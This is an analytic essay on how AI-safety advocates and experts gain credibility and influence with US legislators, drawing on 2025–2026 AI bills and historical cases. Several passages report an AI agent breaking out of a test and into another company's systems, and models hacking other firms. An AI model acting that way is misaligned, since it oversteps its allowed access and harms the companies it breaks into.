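On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls this notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Counting the three co-chairs, 8 of the 29 members are Republicans. The caucus includes about one in ten House Democrats but fewer than one in 25 House Republicans. Republican support is also geographically narrow, since three of the seven Republican founders come from Utah.

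Many caucus members were already active on AI. Five of them (Whitesides, Moran, Harrigan, Lieu and Obernolte) were among the eight House members who sponsored or co-sponsored the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill from July. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the bill's endorsers included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the AI Policy Network, the youth-led group Encode and Google. Several risk groups therefore had a working connection with future caucus members well before the caucus launched.

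Members of the caucus also hold a wide range of views. The superintelligence ban that founding member Greg Casar proposed with Bernie Sanders carries prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. When Whitesides launched the caucus, he rejected a choice between doing nothing and banning AI.

On the same day, Beyer and two founding members, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading developers, create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, and let states set stricter rules.

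The outline includes binding federal standards, independent evaluation of models and a federal floor that states could exceed, all of which advocates had requested two months before. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published their request on 16 September as a letter to Senate leaders, signed by many groups including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The sponsors may have taken these ideas from the advocates, or both may have drawn on state laws and earlier bills. Beyer promised to keep seeking input from "experts and safety leaders", which gives the signatories a reason to contact him.

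### Who got the invitations

If a record of correct warnings earns credibility, then in 2026 legislators should have sought out the people who had warned early. Public accounts of hearings and briefings name some of the people legislators consulted.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Speakers or invitees |
|---|---|---|
| April | Classified briefings for House Homeland Security staff | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
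| 16 April | House Oversight subcommittee roundtable | AI company executives, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, Atkinson, law professor Spencer Overton |
| July | Senator Mark Warner's calls after the break-in | OpenAI employees |
| 16 September | Sanders's closed briefing for senators | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra |
| 30 September | Senate hearing, "Rogue AI" | Chris Painter of METR, law professor Paul Ohm and others; OpenAI's Sam Altman declined |
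| 5 October | New York City Council hearing | Coxon and AI company representatives |

Sanders's briefing is the best evidence for the early warners. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the three speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra. Hinton had been warning publicly since 2023, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Cotra had written about AI takeover for years, but she had also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so we can't tell which qualification got her the invitation. All three suited a host who was about to propose a ban. Sanders would probably have invited them whether or not their forecasts had come true, much as Hall and Deardorff would expect of an ally. Tegmark came away believing lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*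 (Cirrone, 2026).

Hawley's hearing two weeks later is a slightly clearer case, because Hawley doesn't share most AI groups' politics. His witnesses included the president of METR, a research charity that measures how well AI systems can work on their own. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, offered senators reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing. METR had published measurements for years, giving it a record that an aide could check. Hawley also wanted Altman to testify, but Altman declined, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

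Companies appear on almost every line of the table. Warner, the top Democrat on Senate Intelligence, spoke to OpenAI's employees after the break-in because they knew what had happened. OpenAI then emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass safety legislation and offering to help. The company whose agent had caused the incident had access to the offices responding to it. OpenAI's knowledge of the incident can explain that access in a way that an accurate track record can't.

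Anthropic had warned Congress in 2023 and again in April 2026, but in October a leaked draft of its own AI bill put it on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). If its earlier accurate warnings had earned much trust, that trust did not stop people from suspecting the company's motives once it was promoting legislation.

Coxon had almost no record with legislators. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his letter with achieving what years of hearings had not, and notes that other insiders, including Hinton, had given similar warnings. Timing must explain some of the difference, because he posted seven weeks after the break-in. But his message was also more believable on its face. He had given up a job and shares to send it, so economists would not call it cheap talk. And in Morris's terms,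 a warning about AI runs against the bias listeners expect when it comes from someone who profits from AI, but not when it comes from a risk charity. New York's city council speaker asked him to testify within a month, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

One committee's ranking member told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member said this seven weeks after an AI agent had broken out of a test and into another company, so even that had not made this legislator trust people who predict extinction. The member also favoured a select committee on AI because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject. The member, or whoever holds the same seat, is likely to chair a committee in January.

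### Credit for the warning or alarm at the event

Legislators mostly explain their concern about AI by citing events and insiders. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a September letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to computer networks. Beyer cited cyberattacks and warnings from leaders and researchers at the AI companies. Jacobs cited models that hack other companies' systems. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that news of safety alarms inside the companies triggered new Democratic demands in late November. None of the legislators credited a group in these statements for having predicted what happened.

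Politicians seldom thank lobbyists in public, so the silence is weaker evidence than it looks. Hawley and Blumenthal are more revealing, because they heard Russell's testimony in 2023 and were as well placed as anyone in Congress to credit his warning. Yet in 2026 they wrote of doubts that only the incidents had removed. In 2025, however, before any of the incidents, they had already introduced their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. The early testimony may have helped to produce the bill, while the break-in gave them a reason to demand a vote. If so, the warning had influence, but the people who gave it were not necessarily the ones senators called afterwards.

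Voter concern may also explain the timing. The caucus founders cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. Under Hansen's theory, such polling would lead members to look for advisers on AI even if every forecast since 2023 had been wrong.

A clearer test would use warnings that no event has yet confirmed, such as those about biological weapons. If offices are crediting the warners' record, they should now pay more attention to these warnings from the same people, whereas if they are only alarmed, their interest should stay close to what made the news. The main proposals since July concern escaped agents, audits, incident reports and liability, which fits the second explanation rather better, although some of the audits could cover biology too.

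The caucus has also announced that it will call AI developers, technical experts and government officials when the next incident happens. It didn't mention advocacy groups. METR would easily qualify as a technical expert, but a group that mainly collects signatures probably wouldn't.

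## Case histories of whose advice was used when legislators had to decide

Meetings and witness lists show whom legislators hear, but not whose advice they use in making decisions. The records of four decisions are detailed enough to examine whom legislators consulted, how long they had known those people, and whether that history affected the result. Two of the decisions were about AI, one in the US Senate and one in California. In the other two, about cyberattacks and Soviet nuclear weapons, experts seem to have gotten their way because they were ready and already trusted.

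### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Few people noticed at first. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and said two weeks later that she hadn't known the ban was in it, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

Senate rules limit what a budget bill can contain, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Cruz meant to put only $500 million for AI at stake, but advocacy groups warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband grants.

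The Texas Tribune (2025) pointed out that nearly all of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed the ban, so only a handful of the 53 Republicans had to join them to defeat it. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already had, so Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the few senators whose vote could decide the outcome. She had campaigned for years for children's safety online and wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of musicians' voices.

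On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and was supposed to exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would help her child-safety bill get past Cruz.

At 9:55 that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the AI law think tank LawAI, published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis of the new text. They pointed out that it exempted these laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely lose their protection.

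On Monday, several advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. That evening Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Commerce, in an amendment to remove the ban completely. The amendment passed 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on Tuesday.

LawAI probably needed very little standing with Blackburn's office for this to work, because an aide with legal training could check the claim in ten minutes by reading the clause. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* disputed the critics' reading, but a fair chance of losing in court was bad enough for a senator worried about the ELVIS Act. LawAI's lawyers were also quick because they already knew the subject. Their *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025) began as a private memo, written three days before the deal, on an earlier draft.

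Conservative activist Mike Davis and Steve Bannon were also trying to change Blackburn's mind that day. Davis spent Monday morning attacking the compromise on Bannon's podcast, and told Nguyen that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon says he called Blackburn and promised to support her if she backed out. Her office disputes that he persuaded her. Davis also texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's head of government affairs told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis's account was basically accurate.

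*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Blackburn as saying there were "problems with the language". That fits the legal analysis, but a senator who has just reversed herself would rather cite a drafting flaw than a podcast. The analysis may have given her a respectable reason to do what thousands of callers were demanding. The timing doesn't show which one changed her mind, because the analysis and the calls reached her office within the same day.

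### Who had known Blackburn longest

The child-safety groups had the best claim to long-standing credibility with Blackburn. Common Sense Media (2025), Encode and two other groups led a coalition of 77 organizations against the ban in May, and it had grown to more than 140 by 28 June, according to Encode (2025). Blackburn's Senate website hosts a letter from Encode and its partners.

Common Sense Media nonetheless complained that Blackburn and Cruz had developed the compromise without its input. The complaint appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of hostile statements that Cantwell released on the Monday. If the complaint is accurate, one of the country's best-known child-safety groups had no part in drafting a child-safety exemption, even though the senator behind it shared its aims. The groups'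 standing may have made her take their objections seriously afterwards, but it didn't get them consulted when the text would have been easiest to fix.

State officials had a different kind of influence. Encode publicised a letter from 260 state lawmakers, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. A Republican senator has reason to worry about a governor's letter whether or not the governor has a record of accurate briefings. The governors were defending their own powers, and many of them could make trouble for a senator at home.

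The decision was closer than the final score suggests. By Nguyen's count, Blackburn's switch produced a 50–50 split, and Susan Collins of Maine then gave the opponents a majority. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had also rebelled. If so, Blackburn's vote alone may have been enough to defeat the ban. Cruz said the ban could have "passed easily" with her support. Once it was clearly going to lose, almost nobody wanted to be on record as voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

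Transformer gives Encode, ARI and LawAI a lot of credit, but calls the result a victory for opponents of big technology companies more than for AI safety. Blackburn was willing to accept a ban that she thought would still protect children and musicians. Transformer argues that the proposal would have passed if it had covered only laws on catastrophic risk. That may be too pessimistic, since the governors' argument about states' rights would have applied to those laws too, but it seems unlikely that a reporting rule for AI developers would have drawn 9,000 calls in its defence.

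Supporters of the ban tried again, and by November 2025 they were seeking to add it to the annual defence bill (UnHerd, 2025). That attempt also failed. But in March 2026 Blackburn released her own draft federal AI law, which *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes as overriding state laws. Nine months after leading the amendment, she was evidently open to preemption on her own terms, so the advocates had influenced one decision without winning her over to their general position.

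### One senator, two California bills

The same California senator and mostly the same outside groups brought two AI safety bills in consecutive legislative sessions, which allows a rare comparison. The governor vetoed the first on 29 September 2024 and signed the second exactly a year later. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and the outside groups that help develop and promote it are called its sponsors.

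Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* tells how somebody asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out what to say on the drive to his office. Months later she heard that he had taken it to heart and was thinking about how to help. This is one anecdote about the start of a long process, but she clearly had no track record with his office, though whoever arranged the meeting may have had one.

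| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Safety protocols before training a model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Reach | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Fullest duties for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million |
| Oversight | A new state board and auditing standards | Incident reports to the state's emergency office; no compulsory audits |
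| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode | Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Encode |

On the day Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters promised to keep working on AI safety legislation, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Two of the bill's three sponsors returned to sponsor SB 53, which kept the computing threshold and a plan for a public computing cluster. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign. The details of the bills come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and the list of SB 1047's sponsors comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*.

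The legislature passed both bills, so the sponsors already had enough support there in 2024. This weakens the explanation that they succeeded by building up standing over two sessions. They had failed to convince Governor Gavin Newsom, who objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. Years of good relations with legislators' aides may do little for a group when someone outside the legislature makes the decision.

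After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate the most advanced AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so it was hard to dismiss the panel as a front for the bill's sponsors. In Morris's terms, her call for new rules also ran against the expected bias.

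The panel reported on 17 June 2025. Wiener already had a smaller bill moving through the legislature, and 22 days later, on 9 July, he announced amendments based on the panel's recommendations, according to Encode (2025). If Wiener and the sponsors had given up after the veto, or waited for the report before starting a bill, they would probably have missed that year's session. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the governor's office, presents the law as built on the panel's work and quotes the panel's three leaders saying that the law moves towards the principles in their report.

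A less flattering explanation is that Newsom signed a much weaker bill. To meet opponents' objections, legislators had dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Meta called the law a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Chamber of Progress, a technology coalition, opposed it, as it had opposed SB 1047.

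Both explanations are probably partly right. The panel gave Newsom advice from experts he had chosen himself, and the cuts to the bill removed much of the reason to oppose it. We can't tell whether he would have signed the stronger bill with the panel's endorsement, or the weaker one without it.

The idea of independent checks returned a year later, when Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. The bill, written by a different senator, Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for outside organizations to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, quotes him citing that same week's news about AI agents. A provision that Wiener's sponsors had to give up in 2025 was evidently easier to pass, in some form, after the 2026 incidents.

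### A commission with legislators on it

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is the best recent example of advice that Congress followed. Congress created it in 2018 to work out how the country should defend itself against cyberattacks. Senator Angus King of Maine and Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin chaired it, and two other sitting legislators served alongside senior officials and outside experts. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on reporting cyber incidents, and drafted bill text for many of them.

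Nine months later, the public learned that Russian hackers had entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. gabsherm writes in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the incident reporting law Congress passed in 2022 drew heavily on the commission's work, and that the government implemented roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations within about five years. The law requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

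The law took fifteen months to pass after SolarWinds, even though the idea was already on paper and had legislators championing it. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, but Congress still dropped a reporting requirement from that year's defence bill. The requirement passed in March 2022 as part of a government funding package, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and made cyberattacks on American companies seem more likely. In the meantime, the homeland security committees had negotiated many of the details with industry and with each other.

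The commission helped put a reporting law on the agenda and keep it there, but its preparation didn't enable Congress to act quickly. Congress acted only after several shocks, although the text was ready for all of them.

Congress hardly needed time to get to know these advisers, because some of them were members of Congress. King could take a proposal to a colleague without first proving he was honest, and the commission's staff had an official reason to call any committee. No advocacy group has these advantages. A group might persuade Congress to set up a similar commission on AI, or try to get its ideas into that commission's report. Van Hollen's proposed joint committee could become the nearest equivalent.

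### Nunn, Lugar and the Harvard study

The 1991 programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons depended more on outsiders. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in Moscow that August, and thousands of nuclear warheads were spread across several of its republics. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his House counterpart, Les Aspin, tried to move $1 billion from the defence budget into aid for the Soviet Union. Colleagues in both parties disliked sending money to an old enemy during a recession, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in November.

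Within days, Nunn was meeting with a small group of scholars. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, and his colleagues had just finished a study of what could happen to the weapons if the country broke up. William Perry, then at Stanford, had known Nunn since running Pentagon research under President Jimmy Carter. David Hamburg led the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation that had paid for much of the research and for seminars where legislators met experts on the Soviet Union. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican with a strong reputation on foreign policy, joined Nunn in backing a narrower plan to help dismantle and guard the weapons.

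Nunn and Lugar then invited other senators to a breakfast where Carter explained the danger. The Senate approved their plan by 86 votes to 8 before the end of November. The law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on the work. The programme later helped remove all the nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

This case fits the claim that credibility builds slowly better than any of the AI cases does. The senators listened to people they, or someone close to them, had known for years, and a well-timed study helped turn a failed proposal into law within weeks. Carter was less familiar than Perry, but people Nunn trusted backed him.

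Nunn's first plan had failed earlier that month, even though he was probably the most respected voice on defence in the Senate. The second plan had a Republican partner, a smaller cost, and a simpler argument that Americans would be safer if these weapons were destroyed. Nunn's standing was the same both times, so it can't explain why only the second plan passed, although that plan might have failed without it.

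The scholars were also advising someone who already took the problem seriously. Nunn had visited Moscow just after the coup, had come home worried about who controlled the weapons, and had aides working on the problem. What Carter and Perry provided looks a lot like Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy. Much of the story comes from people who attended the meetings, and they would naturally remember them as important.

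### Whether it pays to prepare for a crisis

Many AI risk advocates expect Congress to do little until something goes badly wrong, and then to act in a hurry. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy largely on this assumption. The Center urged Congress to pass its bill at once, but its main strategy was to have the text ready and familiar before a crisis.

gabsherm makes the general case. In a crisis, on this argument, legislators have no time to study a subject or look for new advisers, so the content of the law depends almost entirely on proposals that someone has already written and people whom legislators already trust. The advice that follows is to get to know committee staff years in advance, keep proposals short, and circulate them early enough that an aide will remember them under pressure.

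Besides the cyber law, gabsherm gives two examples. The 2008 bank rescue passed within days, with terms based largely on a three-page Treasury proposal. The Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for some time.

gabsherm concedes that all three laws came from relationships inside government. This is a large concession. The Treasury didn't have to earn access to Congress during a banking collapse, and the Justice Department didn't have to persuade anyone to return its calls after September 11. The examples show that insiders with a plan do well in a crisis. They give little information about a charity with a plan, which may find that aides are too busy with the Treasury to read it.

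"Almost entirely" is too strong even for the bank rescue, because much changed after the first draft. The House voted the bill down before passing a later version, and Congress added oversight bodies and much else to the Treasury's three-page draft. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy troubled mortgage assets, but within weeks it was buying shares in banks.

Choosing only successful laws is also a problem. Suppose 20 finished proposals are ready when each crisis begins, and Congress enacts one of them. Someone who studies only the laws will find a prepared proposal behind every one and conclude that preparation works, even though 19 out of 20 prepared proposals were not enacted. Preparation could still be worth the effort if an unprepared group's chance is one in 200, but no one can work out that chance from a list of crisis laws.

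Cases in which well-prepared advocates failed are easy to find. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Gun-control groups had worked in Washington for decades, had proposals ready, and had most of the public behind them on background checks. A bipartisan bill to extend those checks still failed in the Senate four months later, with 54 votes when it needed 60. The groups faced an opponent that was equally prepared and stronger.

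AI may be another example. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that members introduced within days of the Hugging Face break-in. It is too soon to call this a failure, since the incident reporting law took fifteen months and a new Congress is about to begin. But it does show that a shock and a drafted bill aren't enough to produce a law quickly.

A group also loses contacts while it waits for a crisis. Suppose a group befriends 100 aides and then stops looking for new ones, and a crisis has a one-in-five chance of coming each year. If 30% of aides leave their posts each year, on average about 32 of the 100 will still be there when the crisis comes. If 12% leave each year, about 59 will remain. Donors therefore have to keep paying for the group to meet new aides before it has any results to show.

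Written proposals can outlast the groups that wrote them. In November 2026, ethanelasky still listed the Center for AI Policy's model bill among the ambitious texts that Congress might use after a bigger incident, although the Center had closed the year before. But proposals can go out of date, especially if they define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them.

The LawAI analysis is probably the best evidence that outsiders can benefit from preparation, although it concerned a clause in a bill rather than the response to a catastrophe. LawAI's lawyers had studied the earlier drafts, so they could explain the new one within hours, and allied groups knew where to send the analysis. This kind of preparation is more modest than having a whole law ready, seems easier for a small group, and works in an ordinary week as well as in a crisis.

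There may be many clauses to explain in 2027. ethanelasky reports hearing from people helping draft a bill that it might create government-licensed organizations to evaluate AI models. Some suggested conditions would bar non-profits, groups whose funders have ties to AI companies, or groups that have recently hired from those companies. Any of these could exclude METR or similar evaluators. This account is second-hand, from conversations at a private event, and the wording may never appear in a bill. If it does, an evaluator that knows the right committee counsel will have a much better chance of changing it before the text is public.

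### Republican trust

Some advocates think their movement damaged its standing with Republicans early on. Advocates had worked closely with the Biden administration, and in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. These critics say that by relying on an order that needed no Republican votes, the movement turned a fairly neutral subject into a Democratic one. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

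Green-Lowe accepts much of this criticism. The order did little about catastrophic risk by itself, because a company could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Anything stronger would have needed Congress, where the order made Republicans harder to persuade. Green-Lowe proposes that advocates endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties and hire people from both.

Defenders of the order reasonably answer that few people in 2023 expected Congress to pass anything soon, and that the order got companies and the government used to the idea of testing. Trump also reversed many of Biden's orders on subjects that AI advocates had no part in, and most Republicans already disliked new regulation before 2023, so it is hard to know how much trust the advocates lost because of the order.

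Whatever the damage was, it doesn't seem to have lasted. Green-Lowe found that Republican staffers in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting to learn the new administration's position. When the ban on state AI laws came to a vote that summer, the Heritage Foundation and Republican governors were on the same side as Encode. By 2026 Republicans were co-sponsoring safety bills in both chambers. Advocates who had worked with Biden's White House may still have trouble in some Republican offices, but newer groups such as ARI, which presents itself as bipartisan, quickly found Republican allies.

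### What a mixed coalition can do

There is some evidence that having varied supporters helps a bill get noticed. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2020) compared the interest groups behind thousands of bills in Congress and found that committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. It didn't find the same pattern for bills whose supporters gave more in campaign donations.

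One plausible reason is that a chair wants to spend the committee's time on bills that can pass. If a hospital association, a union and a church group all want the same thing, the chair can expect fewer fights later. A group with little standing of its own can therefore be taken seriously because of its allies. The result is a correlation, though, and some groups probably join a bill because they can already see that it will advance.

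By that standard, the coalition against the ban on state laws was very good. Cantwell's list of statements opposing it includes ones from a dockworkers' union, screenwriters, a road safety group, a church ministry, a digital rights organization and the association of state legislatures. Conservative activists were also attacking the ban.

ARI's September 2026 letter has a narrower range of signatories. About eight of the 20 organizations work mainly on AI, and most of the rest are consumer, technology or good-government groups. The Institute for Family Studies is the most obviously conservative name. No union, church or industry association signed it. A Republican aide would find few organizations on the list that her boss already listens to.

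In another way, the letter went further than anything in the 2025 campaign. It told senators that the most advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Common Sense Media all signed it. At least six of the signatories, or their sister groups, had publicly fought the ban on state laws a year earlier. Transformer had warned that AI safety groups could win only when their interests matched those of stronger allies. By 2026 some of those allies had adopted the safety groups' central claim, which an aide would find more persuasive from Consumer Reports than from a group founded to make it.

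The letter didn't produce a law. AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* quotes its co-director, Amba Kak, on why passing a law is harder than blocking one: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Senate procedure adds to the difficulty. Opponents of the ban needed 51 votes to remove it from one bill, and each could vote for a different reason. A safety law will usually need 60 senators to accept the same text, including its effect on the state laws that the earlier coalition formed to save.

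## Whether a new organization can buy standing quickly

AI risk groups have some very rich donors, and a donor who wants 60 senators to agree on one text has good reason to look for a quick way to gain standing. Money can pay for staff whom offices already know, fellows, campaign donations, election advertising and work with coalition partners. Some of these bring access and some bring credibility. Election advertising mostly makes legislators fear losing their seats if they oppose the group. A frightened legislator may change a vote without believing anything the group says, so the group can gain influence without gaining standing.

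### Hiring people whom offices already know

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) already had some standing when it started. Brad Carson, who leads it, represented Oklahoma in the House as a Democrat from 2001 to 2005 and later held senior posts at the Pentagon. ARI went public in 2024 and hired former congressional aides from both parties. About a year later, Transformer gave it a good share of the credit for defeating the ban on state AI laws. By September 2026, Consumer Reports and Common Cause had signed its letter to Senate leaders.

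Credibility is usually said to take longer than that to build. But ARI's staff had earned their reputations in earlier jobs, so its donors were paying for years of past work. Carson's own House contacts were probably the smaller part of ARI's standing, because at the average rates of House turnover since 1998, fewer than one in five of his former colleagues would still have been there when ARI started. An aide who left Congress last year knows far more of the people who work there now.

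Hiring former aides can involve a delay, because the most senior ones can't lobby their old office for a year after leaving. Their contacts can also lose value. Lobbyists lose about a quarter of their revenue when a senator they worked for leaves office, and an advocacy group's hires presumably suffer a similar loss. If a hire resigns, the group can lose the relationships too, unless colleagues have been sitting in on the meetings.

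A committee counsel may be sure that a former aide they worked with is honest and understands how bills pass, but have no idea whether that aide can tell a good safety test from a bad one. A group that hires only Washington veterans will get its calls returned, but it will need someone else to answer technical questions.

### Putting people inside the offices

People can also move in the other direction, from lobbying into government. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) followed 815 lobbyists from 412 firms who took government jobs between 2001 and 2020, three-quarters of them in Congress. Revenue at the firms they left rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year. The rise was around 40% when the lobbyist went to Congress and 20% for a federal agency, though the agency estimate is less certain.

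All of the gain came from existing clients, who paid about a third more each, and the firms attracted no new ones. The gain was clear only for the first two half-years. Later estimates are smaller, and the true effect could be zero. The lobbyists stayed in government for about three and a half years on average, so the firms mostly still had their contact when the extra money faded. Egerod and McCrain had no theoretical reason to expect this. Perhaps clients pay most for a contact who was recently working on their business. Contacts on committee staffs kept their value longer, which is mildly encouraging for groups that care about detailed bills.

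A donor can pay for a fellow, someone who works in a congressional office for a year or so on an outside programme's money. The Horizon Fellowship places technology experts in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists with members and committees. For the office, a fellow is the purest form of the subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe, a free expert who works on whatever the office wants. According to Transformer, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, instead trains aides who already work in Congress and the administration.

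In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI in Congress and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy is among the largest funders of work on AI risk, and its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Critics argued that the fellows could shift Congress's attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to extinction risk and to licensing rules that might suit the leading AI companies. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a long-established scientific association.

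Horizon replied that it promotes no policy agenda and that its fellows work for their host offices, not for its funders. Defenders also pointed out that Congress has used externally funded fellows since the 1970s. Kevin Kosar, a scholar of Congress, told Transformer that such programmes are broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on the private technology sector for people it could hire itself. His co-author on an earlier proposal estimates that a modern replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment would cost nearly $100 million a year.

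A foundation can affect what Congress hears without instructing fellows, by funding programmes that attract people with certain worries. But the dispute produced much better evidence about who paid than about whether the money changed what the fellows did.

Funding fellowships buys a group standing only indirectly, at best. If an office comes to trust a fellow, its trust is in the fellow, who may disagree with the funder or be unimpressed by the group it favours. The more reliable gain is that someone in the office can now understand a technical memo, which helps any group that writes good ones, including the funder's opponents. But if colleagues learn about the money from a newspaper and not from the fellow, they could become more suspicious of everyone connected with the arrangement.

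### What donors get

Of the ways to buy standing, donations are the easiest to test. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted House members to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, all represented by members of the same party who hadn't co-sponsored the bill, the group found about a dozen supporters who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting.

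Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and picked one from each set at random. The email to those 64 offices asked for a meeting with "local campaign donors". The email to the other 127 called the same sort of people "local constituents" and otherwise differed only in wording changed to match. Neither version claimed that anyone had donated to the member. The group sent at most one reminder and counted an office as refusing if it hadn't answered within three weeks.

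| Most senior person the group met | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or higher | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

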